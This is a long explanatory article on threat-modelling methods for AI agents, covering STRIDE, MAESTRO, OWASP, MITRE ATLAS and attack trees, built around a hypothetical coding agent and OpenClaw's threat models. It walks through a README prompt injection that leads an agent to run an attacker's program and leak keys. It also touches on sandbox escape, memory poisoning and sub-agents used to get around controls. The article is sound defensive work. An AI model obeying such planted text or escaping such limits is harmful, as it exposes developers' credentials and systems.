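# Threat modelling for AI agent systems: keeping delegated tools and spawned processes in scope

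## What a threat model is and what an AI agent adds to it

A threat model is a written account of a system's parts, the threats to them and the controls against those threats. Some vendors call it a security model. Software companies have written threat models since the 1990s, usually while a product is still being designed, because a flaw costs less to fix in a design than in code that customers already run.

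An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands, querying a remote service or starting a second agent, and ordinary software carries them out. Most threat modelling practice applies to agents unchanged. Agents are difficult to model because they act through components that their developers may not have written, some of which are created only while the agent runs, and because nobody can list in advance the order in which the agent will use them.

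*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo to Microsoft's product teams, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. The words "or otherwise" matter for agents because a coding agent can do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

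An asset is something of value that the system must protect. An adversary is a person or group who might try to harm an asset, and a control is any measure that prevents or limits the harm. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists four assets: the data an agent can reach, the keys and passwords it holds, the machines it runs on, and the integrity of its own behaviour. The adversaries in the survey include outsiders who type hostile requests, suppliers of tampered plug-ins, insiders, and intruders who have taken over a service that the agent relies on. Another adversary never interacts with the agent directly, but publishes a page or document that the agent later reads.

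### The four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) divides threat modelling into four questions. Adam Shostack settled their wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to rephrase them.

The first question is "What are we working on?" The team answers by describing the system, usually with a sketch. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" invites the team to analyse everything that already exists, and changes to finished software are expensive. He would have each team look at its own part, so a mobile app team would consider the app and a server team the servers. Ideally the two teams then work together to find threats to the whole system.

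Limiting a threat model to current work is sensible and saves effort, but for agents it can miss threats. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues warn in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, that threats often appear only when somebody joins systems, because this breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. A release that connects an old, reviewed command tool to a new source of text joins systems in this way. A team that asks only what it is working on right now may examine the new source but not the old tool.

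"What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad so that people without security training can answer it. For each answer, the team then asks "What are we going to do about it?" It can add a control, remove the feature, pass the risk to someone else, or accept the risk and record why. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2017) estimates that 80–90% of issues in the organisations he has worked with have a reasonably straightforward fix. That is a consultant's impression of conventional software, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for agents.

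The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It began as a mechanical check of whether the team has a diagram, found some threats, filed them as bugs and fixed them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, words the question as whether the job was "good enough", and puts continuous refinement ahead of a single delivery. Neither version gives a way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Hernan and colleagues conceded that the field had no well-established one. A small step that helps is to follow Shostack's advice to write down every sentence that starts with "I assume" and check afterwards whether it was right.

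### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Most teams answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram, a sketch of where data rests, what handles it and where it travels. Engineers drew such diagrams in the 1970s, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* describes the trust boundary as the critical later addition. The diagram has five kinds of element:

- A process is a running program, or a task that turns input into output.
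- A data store is a file, a database or anything else that keeps data.
- An external entity is a person or a piece of software outside the team's control. Older texts call it an interactor.
- A data flow is an arrow that shows data moving between the other elements.
- A trust boundary is a dashed line where data or control passes between parts that the designers trust differently.

Authors use slightly different tests to place the dashed line. Shostack draws it around whatever the team directly controls. Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again* puts one wherever a component does not trust its neighbour, and always between components that run with different privileges. These tests mostly give the same result for a web application, but they can give different results for an agent. A command that the agent starts may run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, so control and privilege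 are the same on both sides, even though a stranger's text may have prompted the command.

Hernan and colleagues also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads it, and a process must carry data from a person to a disk. They test the rules on a fictional company's sales system. In the first sketch, data enters an analysis database and nobody reads it. For security purposes, the reader belongs in the diagram, even though a designer might call it out of scope. Their revised version also reduces the salespeople's laptops to plain external entities, because an attacker need not run the company's software or follow its protocols. If a part is missing from the diagram, the team never asks what could go wrong with it. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* warns that such omissions risk putting a vulnerable system into use.

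### STRIDE

Once the team has the diagram, it needs a way to identify threats. Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm. Shostack, who helped them do it, reported in 2007 that brainstorming worked much better with some structure, and he published the chart his group used. The structure was STRIDE, six categories of threat that Kohnfelder and Garg had proposed in 1999. Each category corresponds to a security property that the threat destroys. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter from a University of Wisconsin-Madison course co-written by one of STRIDE's inventors, gives more examples.

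| Category | Property at stake | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker forges the sender of an e-mail | Kohnfelder and Garg |
| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker alters a packet as it crosses a local network | Shostack |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user changes a file and then denies it | Shostack |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An error message shows the full path of a program | University of Wisconsin-Madison |
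| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker fills a database until it stops serving requests | Hernan and colleagues |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A user with limited rights gains an administrator's rights | Shostack |

Not every category applies to every element. In Hernan and colleagues' chart, a process is open to all six. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. The amount of work therefore depends on which elements the diagram contains. A system that keeps starting new processes adds six categories to check each time, compared with three for a new data flow or store and two for a new external entity.

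The STRIDE checklist does not cover every threat. In an example from the Wisconsin chapter, a medical device's faulty configuration injures a patient, which fits none of the six STRIDE categories. Later authors have extended the list for agents. Completing the checklist also does not prove that a system is secure, because components that each resist spoofing may still be open to it in combination.

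### One turn of an agent

OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of its operation. The main component to examine is the harness, the software around the language model that supplies its context (the text it works from), runs its tool calls and applies permissions.

A turn begins when the user types a request. The harness assembles a prompt containing the available tools, standing instructions, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder, and finally the request, and sends it to the language model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to the project's README file, the introductory document found in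 most software projects. The model proposes a shell command that prints the file, but the command has no effect on the machine until the harness runs it. The harness then adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and one turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

The tools differ in what runs when the agent calls them. The shell tool starts new programs on the user's computer. These programs, and any programs they start in turn, are spawned processes. Other tools come from tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent, often over a shared format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin gives the example of a server that supplies weather forecasts. A tool may also start a sub-agent, which does part of the task for the agent that started it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code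 works* mentions such tools in the company's own coding agent. According to Anthropic's glossary, sub-agents run within one session and report only to their parent.

Restrictions do not cover all of these equally. Codex has a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, change or contact. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. The statement "the agent runs in a sandbox" would therefore be true of only some of the tools in the prompt.

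All tool output goes into the same context as the user's request, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as instructions. Dehghantanha describes a user asking a coding assistant to find a popular project and set up a local copy. An attacker has added a line to the project's README that tells any AI to download and run a program. The assistant reads the README and includes the instruction in its plan, and the shell tool runs the attacker's program. The survey calls this indirect injection, as distinct from direct injection, where the attacker types the hostile text into the agent's input. Cleaning the input and marking the source of each piece of text both help, but the survey does not yet consider them reliable.

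A hostile line can also take effect long after it enters the prompt. Each prompt in Codex contains the whole previous prompt plus new material, so a sentence that entered at the third step is still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. Dehghantanha concludes that designers should treat the language model as an untrusted code generator and protect the system with a trusted computing base, the parts whose compromise would undermine everything else.

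### Why the code does not show the order of actions

A reviewer can read a conventional program's code and see which function runs next if a payment fails. An agent's harness doesn't lay out the steps of a task this way. Its central loop runs whatever permitted tool call the language model returns. The model's output depends on its training, the whole prompt, and usually some randomness in how the software picks each word. By the tenth step, that prompt may consist largely of file contents and command output that did not exist when anyone reviewed the code.

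An agent that has three tools and makes ten calls in a turn can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of tool names. For a hundred calls, the number has 48 digits. These counts ignore the arguments, which account for most of the variety because a shell tool accepts arbitrary commands, including one that runs a script the agent has just written.

Ordinary software has the same property. A web browser runs whatever script a page contains, and because its makers cannot predict the script, they restrict what it can touch. The same approach suits agents, because an agent's code does determine which tools the harness offers at the start, what checks it makes before it runs a call, and which credentials it hands over. A threat model can record these for each surface, meaning any part through which the agent can receive input or cause an effect, along with that surface's authority, the set of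 actions it can carry out with the permissions and credentials it holds. This record can go out of date mid-conversation because, as Bolin notes, an MCP server can change its list of tools on the fly.

### An example agent in three releases

Suppose a company sells software developers a coding agent built from ordinary parts. The company ships three releases but does a security review only for Release 1.

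| Release | Surface | What it does | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File tools | Read and edit files in the project folder | Yes |
| 1 | Shell | Runs commands | Yes |
| 1 | Processes started by the shell | Compile, test and fetch code | Yes |
| 2 | Tool server | Offers tools to search and update bug reports | No |
| 2 | Remote service behind it | Holds the bug reports | No |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Take over parts of a task | No |
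| 3 | Background jobs | Keep running after the turn ends | No |
| 3 | Persistent memory | Keeps notes for later sessions | No |

The reviewers' diagram for Release 1 has three external entities at its edges: the developer who types requests, the outside service that runs the language model, and a public code host that holds other people's software. The four processes inside are the harness, the file tools, the shell and the spawned processes. One symbol represents all the spawned processes because they sit behind the same boundary. The two data stores are the project folder and the conversation history.

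Nine flows connect these elements. The harness exchanges data with the developer, the model service, the conversation history, the file tools and the shell. The file tools read and write the project folder. The shell starts the spawned processes and collects their output. The spawned processes also read and write the project folder, and they fetch code from the code host.

Dashed lines mark three trust boundaries. One separates the harness from the model service, whose output is treated as untrusted. Another separates the developer's computer from the code host. The third encloses the shell and the spawned processes, on the assumption that the company's sandbox contains both. The file tools stand outside the sandbox and depend on the harness to check every path.

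The diagram shows the path of the README attack. The hostile line goes from the code host through a version-control program, a spawned process, into the project folder. The file tools read it and pass it to the harness, which sends it to the model service. A tool call comes back to the harness and goes on to the shell. The agent uses all of these flows in its normal work, so the team cannot simply delete the dangerous one. The code host is on the diagram only because somebody asked who besides the developer writes to the project folder. Without that question, the folder would look like the developer's own material, and the diagram would not show where the attack starts.

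STRIDE produces 63 questions: 24 for the four processes, 27 for the nine flows, 6 for the two stores and 6 for the three external entities. Release 2 adds a process, an external entity and two flows, which bring another 14 questions. After that release, anyone who can file a bug report can supply text to an agent that can run shell commands.

Release 3 adds two kinds of process, sub-agents and background jobs, and one store, persistent memory. With only one flow each, they add 24 questions. Real sub-agents would need more flows, since they make their own calls to the model service and the tools. Background jobs keep acting after the final message has returned control to the developer. Persistent memory can carry a planted sentence into sessions that start long after the original file is gone. The review therefore answered 63 questions and left at least 38 unasked. This count measures the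 remaining work but is a poor guide to the danger, since one unasked question about the bug tracker could matter more than a dozen about the conversation history.

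## How threat models for agents are drawn up

Methods for modelling threats to agents differ mainly in what an analyst has to list. STRIDE covers the components and flows in a diagram, while MAESTRO covers the layers of an agent's architecture. OWASP and MITRE publish lists of known threats and attack techniques. Attack trees start from a harm and work back to the steps that would cause it. For each method, it is useful to check whether an analyst using it would list a sub-agent or a process that a tool started.

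### Components and flows: STRIDE

STRIDE has no current edition, and teams still use its six categories from 1999. The analyst examines one part of a system diagram at a time, so each threat in the resulting list of threats and controls belongs to one element or flow.

For the Release 1 agent, six of the 63 questions concern the spawned processes. Under information disclosure, the analyst asks whether a downloaded program could read the developer's keys, and checks which folders the sandbox lets it open. Under denial of service, the analyst might consider a runaway test that fills the disk. Under repudiation, the analyst finds that the conversation history records the command the agent ran, but nothing on the diagram records which program changed which file.

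Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* uses STRIDE more coarsely, giving one example risk per category for the whole toolkit. The toolkit checks an agent's actions against company policy before they run. Microsoft draws trust boundaries between humans and agents, between agents, between agents and tools, and between agents and the systems that build and release software. Because one boundary lies between agents, the analysis covers delegation that gives another agent too much authority. It also covers shell commands, at the boundary between agents and tools, but not the processes those commands start.

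The toolkit's threat model also covers ways to disable its protection by accident. If nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action. If a tool is registered under an unexpected name, rules that match its usual name don't apply. Microsoft credits these findings to an outside red team (testers who play the attacker), so it may not have found them in its own STRIDE analysis.

### Architectural layers: MAESTRO

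Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The method divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. The right-hand column below shows where the parts of the Release 1 agent would go.

| Layer | Typical threats | Release 1 parts |
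|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Model theft, hidden backdoors | Model service |
| 2. Data operations | Poisoned or stolen data | Project folder, conversation history |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Compromised software libraries | Harness, file tools, shell |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised containers, movement between machines | Developer's computer, sandbox, spawned processes |
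| 5. Evaluation and observability | Evasion of monitoring, leaks through logs | None |
| 6. Security and compliance | Attacks on AI security tools | Path checks, permission rules |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Impersonated agents, misused tools | Developer, code host |

An analyst sorts the system's parts into the layers, goes through the threats for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. For example, an intruder might break into a server in layer 4 and use it to plant false data in layer 2. The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, puts them in place, and keeps monitoring.

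A fixed list of layers can reveal omissions that a diagram of what the designers built would not show. For Release 1, the empty layer is the most informative because it shows that the designers included no means of monitoring the agent.

The method is less helpful with spawned processes. Huang's threats for layer 4 cover containers, the software that manages them, and hijacked computing resources, but not programs that an agent's tools start. An analyst who had already thought of spawned processes could put them in layer 4, but nothing there would prompt an analyst to consider them. The method is more helpful with sub-agents. Huang describes a hierarchical pattern in which some agents control others, and warns that an attacker who takes over the controlling agent can direct the rest. An analyst who reads that far will probably ask whether the system has subordinate agents.

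The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers, up from seven. They fall into three domains, which the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes in more detail. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge. Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and tools and spawned processes would presumably go here. Layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. Most published examples still use the seven-layer edition, which Leath and Huang's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026) brings into automated build pipelines.

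### Known threats and techniques: OWASP and ATLAS

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and labelled it the 2026 edition (OWASP, 2025). OWASP says more than 100 specialists contributed. A longer companion document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, contains numbered threats and playbooks of countermeasures. The analyst decides whether each risk applies and, if so, looks up the countermeasures. The table lists the ten risks as given in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), each with an example from Release 1.

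| OWASP risk | What it could mean for Release 1 |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A line in a README redirects the agent |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses the shell to delete the wrong folder |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A command uses the developer's saved passwords |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The code host supplies a tampered library |
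| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The shell runs a script that the developer never wanted |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A hostile line stays in the conversation history |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Does not apply |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong edit spoils every later step |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The developer approves a harmful command on the agent's advice |
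| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

The "does not apply" in row seven would be wrong by Release 3, which adds sub-agents. A list like this reminds an analyst to ask about sub-agents, but only if someone goes through it again for the new release.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. It sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) put version 5.0.0 at 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. That version also began to rate the evidence for each technique:

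- "Feasible" means that researchers have made it work.
- "Demonstrated" means that it worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in the first group aimed at agents. Version 5.0.0 of MITRE's *ATLAS* included tampering with an agent's configuration and poisoning its context, with separate entries for a single conversation thread and for lasting memory. *ATLAS* (2026) is a newer edition, numbered 2026.07.

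ATLAS is a catalogue, so analysts can use it either to look for threats or to label threats they have already found. The output is a threat list with standard identifiers, which lets a team compare its system with reported attacks. In Release 1, the README attack would count as indirect prompt injection, followed by thread poisoning because the line stays in the conversation. Memory poisoning becomes relevant in Release 3, which has persistent memory. For spawned processes, the closest match may be "Escape to Host", in which an attacker breaks out of a sandbox through an agent's tool. An unofficial wiki page, *MITRE ATLAS*, says this entry was added in February 2026, but also says that the page's version details come mainly from a vendor.

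MITRE has also begun to turn the catalogue into tests, using scripts that reproduce attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots (MITRE, 2026). These lists, like Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes, best cover attacks that somebody has already seen or imagined, so a team whose system has an unusual attack surface may find nothing about it in any of them.

### Attack paths: scenarios and attack trees

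An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. If an AND joins the conditions, the attacker needs all of them, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one. If an OR joins them, any one is enough for the attacker, so the defender must block them all.

Schneider, who reviews the security of agent systems, builds such trees as part of an eight-step method that he first published in February 2026 and has since revised.

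1. Sort the system into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents.
2. List the ways in which an attacker could introduce hostile material in each zone.
3. Trace realistic attacks from one zone to the next.
4. Turn the most dangerous ones into attack trees.
5. Label each condition with the matching OWASP risk.
6. Choose controls.
7. Ask what would happen if each control failed or an attacker knew about it.
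8. Check whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

To keep the goal specific, Schneider writes it as a short story from the attacker's point of view. For Release 1, the story might be: "As the author of a public code project, I want a developer's agent to run my program, so that I can copy the developer's keys." An AND joins these five conditions:

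- The hostile line reaches the project folder.
- The agent reads the line and follows it. (The line can arrive through the file tools OR through a shell command that prints the file.)
- The shell accepts the command.
- The spawned process can read the keys.
- The spawned process can send the keys to the attacker.

Blocking access to the keys would stop this attack even if the agent followed the hostile line exactly. The block would have to cover the shell as well as the file tools, because the shell can print the same file. The last condition is difficult to remove, because spawned processes need to contact the code host and the attacker can have an account there. A rule that allows connections only to the code host would still let the keys reach the attacker.

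The attack tree includes spawned processes because the harm happens in them. It would be less likely to include a background job that harms nobody in the scenario. Schneider's fifth zone prompts the analyst to think about other agents, but an ordinary attack tree includes a sub-agent only if somebody traces a path through one.

For the sixth step, Schneider uses OWASP's May 2026 table linking the ten risks to requirements in AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. One requirement, on preventing unauthorised actions, directly addresses six of the ten risks. OWASP cautions that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so a company could meet that requirement and still leave the path to the developer's keys open.

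Analysts can also draw attack paths from real incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that a MITRE team did this for attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for choke points, the techniques that attackers relied on. MITRE's *Blog Posts* mentions Attack Flow, a tool for drawing these paths. A new product may not have had any incidents to draw on yet.

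### What each method would bring to an analyst's attention

| Method | A sub-agent | A process that a tool started |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Only if it is on the diagram | Only if it is on the diagram |
| MAESTRO | Probably, because of the hierarchical pattern | Not by name |
| OWASP Top 10 | Probably, because of ASI07 | Possibly, because of ASI05 |
| ATLAS | Only if a relevant technique involves one | Only if a relevant technique involves one |
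| Attack paths | If a path runs through one, or if the analyst uses Schneider's zones | Usually, if the attacker's goal involves running code |

None of the methods guarantees that an analyst will list either one, and with STRIDE the result depends entirely on the diagram. Suppose the Release 1 reviewers had drawn the shell but not the programs it starts. The diagram would then lack the symbol for spawned processes, its three flows, and the code host, which nothing else connects to. That would remove 17 questions and leave 46. The team could answer all of them and still miss the README attack, which starts at the code host. Hernan and colleagues' rules for spotting a bad diagram would not catch the omission, because the file tools would still read and write the project folder.

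MAESTRO and Schneider's method have much the same weakness, because both begin by sorting parts the analyst already knows about. The public playbook *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has the analyst map components and data flows in its second phase and look for threats in its sixth. If the reviewers had forgotten spawned processes, layer 4 would still contain the developer's computer and the sandbox, and would look complete.

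The OWASP list depends less on the diagram, because ASI05 leads the analyst to ask where unexpected code might run, whatever the diagram shows. The analyst may still answer only "in the shell" and leave out a test program that the shell starts or a server that the test program leaves running.

### The dispute over STRIDE

Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, is poorly suited to autonomous behaviour, and does not explicitly address interactions between agents. He still considers it a good starting point if the team adds categories for AI. The counterargument is that the six categories describe effects on a system, whatever the cause, so they still apply once the analyst has put the agent's parts on the diagram. Data poisoning, for instance, is tampering with stored training data, and a STRIDE analysis would miss it only if the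 diagram left out that data.

An example from the security company Bishop Fox lends the reply some support. *Taking Maestro in Stride* applies MAESTRO to an agent that books flights. The first threat is denial of service, a STRIDE category, which is assigned to MAESTRO's foundation model layer. It arises because the computing resources cannot keep up with demand.

Schneider's objection is more specific. He imagines a STRIDE review that approves the e-mail intake, document search, planner and tool connections of a company's AI assistant one by one. He argues that such a review would have passed a system open to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. His example is hypothetical, but the README attack can serve as a similar test.

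| Step | Reviewing the part alone | Following the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| A spawned process saves the README in the project folder | Acceptable: the developer asked for the project | A stranger's text is in the folder |
| The file tools pass the README to the harness | Acceptable: the agent may read the folder | The stranger's text is in the prompt |
| The model service returns a command | Acceptable: the reply is genuine and nobody altered it | The stranger has influenced the command |
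| The shell accepts the command | Acceptable: the agent may use the shell | Elevation of privilege |
| A spawned process copies the developer's keys | Information disclosure, if the sandbox lets it read them | Information disclosure |

The elevation of privilege is obvious when the whole path is considered, because somebody who could only publish text can now run a program on the developer's computer. An analyst who takes one element at a time may never compare what the publisher of the text could do with what the command can do. STRIDE has the right categories for this path, but the usual procedure for applying them is weak. Schneider more or less agrees, writing that applying STRIDE to the attack path would expose the problem.

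Huang has a stronger case when there is no attacker. If the agent misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder, an analyst can file the lost data under tampering or denial of service, but none of the six STRIDE categories would have led the analyst to ask beforehand how the agent might misread its task. A team that uses STRIDE for agents should add that question and follow the most dangerous paths from beginning to end.

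An experiment would give better evidence on the methods. Researchers would give analysts of similar experience the same system and the same number of hours, assign each a method at random, and compare their findings with flaws already known to be in the system. Huang instead argues from the design of the frameworks, and Schneider from his own reviews. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype network-monitoring agent and analysed it with MAESTRO. Their work shows that people can apply MAESTRO to a working system, but not whether STRIDE would have found fewer threats.

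### A finished example: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that people instruct through WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat services, and extend with downloadable add-ons called skills. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model from February 2026, opens with a table of the components in scope, five trust boundaries and six data flows. It then describes 22 threats, arranged by ATLAS tactic, and covers how each attack works, which parts it affects, what protection exists, how much risk remains and what to do about it.

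The draft's entry on stolen credentials describes how a malicious skill could read passwords and keys from configuration files, which OpenClaw had no specific protection against. It rates the remaining risk as critical because skills run with the agent's privileges, and recommends sandboxing skills and storing credentials separately.

The draft also ranks 13 of the 22 threats by likelihood and impact, and combines some of them into three attack chains. The ranking omits manipulation of a tool's arguments, even though the entry for that threat lists the remaining risk as high. ATLAS mostly provides the labels. OpenClaw tells contributors they don't need to know the framework, because reviewers match each submission to it later.

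The scope table includes MCP servers, but none of the 22 entries deals with them specifically. Sub-agents do not appear in the scope table, the data flows or the threats, although the draft states that nothing is explicitly out of scope. A later version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, replaces that statement with a reference to a separate list of exclusions, but its scope table and data flows still omit sub-agents.

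OpenClaw had a tool for creating sub-agents. In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Huang (2026) applied MAESTRO to the product's source code 16 days after the February draft and listed 39 threats, three of which concern sub-agents. An attacker might create a sub-agent with wider permissions, several sub-agents might work together to get around a control, and sub-agents' actions are hard to trace because they have no formal proof of identity.

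This is not good evidence that MAESTRO finds more threats than ATLAS. Huang worked from the code, where a tool for creating sub-agents is hard to overlook, so MAESTRO's seven layers may have contributed little to the finding. The totals are also a poor measure. OpenClaw's *Threat Model*, another page with the same draft number and also arranged by ATLAS tactic, lists 37 threats instead of 22. This is partly because it counts a malicious skill three times, as a way to gain access, to run code and to keep access. It also includes threats missing from the shorter list, such as command injection through an MCP server. None of the three lists has a separate entry for a program that keeps running after the agent's command has finished.

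## Scope: what a threat model includes, trusts and leaves out

OpenClaw's February draft omitted sub-agents without explanation, so a reader cannot tell whether its authors judged them harmless or forgot about them. A good scope statement gives the reason for each omission.

The scope of a threat model is the set of parts, actors and conditions it is meant to cover. The parts are surfaces such as the shell. The actors are the people and programs whose behaviour the team has considered, from someone who writes a hostile README to an agent that makes an honest mistake. The conditions are the settings under which the model's claims hold. They matter because a sandbox that protects a developer's keys by default stops protecting them if the developer switches it off.

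### Terms that are easy to confuse with scope

| Term | Question it answers | Release 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the threat model claim to cover? | The parts on the reviewers' diagram |
| System boundary | Which components does somebody approve as one system? | The software the company ships |
| Trust boundary | Where does data or control pass between parts that the team trusts differently? | Between the harness and the model service, among others |
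| Trusted computing base | Which parts would defeat the system's security if an attacker took them over? | The harness, the sandbox and the developer's operating system |

The system boundary is mainly administrative. NIST, the American standards agency, defines it in its glossary as all the components that an official authorises for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own authorisation.

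A threat model's scope can be wider or narrower than the system boundary. The code host lies outside Release 1's system boundary because another organisation runs it, but the threat model has to include it because the README attack starts there. Persistent memory lies inside Release 3's system boundary, but the company's only review did not include it.

### Why the model's output is untrusted

Dehghantanha puts four things in an agent's trusted computing base:

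- the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its system prompt (its standing instructions)
- the software that runs tools, including sandboxes and checks on the form of each tool call
- the store of secrets and the means of issuing credentials
- the private documents the agent searches, and the software that indexes them

User input, outside content and the output of tools and plug-ins are not in the base.

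A threat model can trust the weights and still treat the model as an untrusted code generator, because the two judgements concern different failures. If somebody tampers with the weights, for example to plant a hidden trigger, every safeguard that relies on the model may fail, so the weights need protection. Untampered weights can still produce a harmful command when an attacker has written part of the prompt. Dehghantanha tells designers to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

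*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with traditional parts of a trusted computing base, such as the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a computer from running data as code. The no-execute bit works every time, but a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a rule. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

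Current models do better than that example. Anthropic reports that in one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. That is a useful defence, but a company that relied on it alone would be exposed to attackers who keep trying.

Published designs differ on whether the language model belongs in the trusted base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places it outside and requires every action the model proposes to pass deterministic checks before it takes effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) similarly proposes a base of five components, none of which contains a language model. *AgentKernel* (2026) keeps two classifiers built on language models inside its base because they decide what content reaches the agent and what the agent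 may do. It lists their inclusion as a limitation.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the team asks what each security property depends on. Suppose Release 1's sandbox blocks access to the developer's keys. The keys then stay safe whatever command the model proposes, so the model is outside the base for that property. The agent may also edit everything in the project folder. If the company promises that the agent will not delete the wrong file there, that promise depends on the model and on whatever approval the developer gives. The model is therefore in the base for that property, even if the company's documents place it outside.

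Agent systems also depend on ordinary software. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a system for checking an agent's tool calls, leaves most of the harness out of its trusted computing base but notes that the system still depends on parts of it, such as the code that intercepts each call. *Agent libOS* (2026) gives an unusually frank list of what it trusts, including the Python interpreter, the storage software, the host operating system, and the human operator at the moment of approving an action.

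### Four statuses for a surface

| Status | What the threat model contains | Release 1 example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Threats, controls and test results | The file tools |
| Trusted by assumption | The assumption and what would fail if it were false | The developer's operating system |
| Excluded with a named owner | Who covers the part, and how the team checks the interface | The inside of the model service |
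| Never considered | Nothing | A tool server that a developer adds later |

When a team assumes that part of the system can be trusted, it relies on that part and bears the risk of being wrong. If the team excludes the part instead, it relies on another party to find and fix the flaws. Accepting a known risk differs from both because the team has examined the threat and recorded a decision, so the part can still count as covered.

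One component may need more than one status. For example, the model service's vendor is responsible for its computers, but the agent's makers have to handle whatever text the service returns.

Nobody can list surfaces they haven't considered. People find these surfaces when they compare the threat model with the actual product, or receive a bug report that fits nothing in the model. The threat model for Apache Magpie (2026), a set of skills and tools that helps software maintainers handle security reports and code changes, has a category for such reports. If a report matches no exclusion, disclaimer or promised property, the maintainers label it MODEL-GAP and escalate it.

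Magpie also records the source of each claim, which may be a maintainer's document, a maintainer's confirmation, an unconfirmed assumption, or an inference from the code. Only claims from the first two sources can justify closing a report. This rule is sensible because without it, a team could close a report about a surface it had forgotten by assuming the surface was out of scope. Old features are especially easy to forget, as in the IDEsaster findings on AI code editors, covered in a later section.

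### When an exclusion is safe

Excluding part of a system from a threat model leaves the work of securing it to someone else, but the developer can still be harmed if that part fails. For example, if an outside company leaks the developer's bug reports, the developer suffers the leak no matter who was responsible for preventing it. An exclusion is therefore safe only if somebody else actually covers the excluded part and somebody checks the interface between it and the rest of the system.

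NIST's definition already contains the first condition. It excludes only connected systems that are *separately authorised*, not every system that belongs to someone else.

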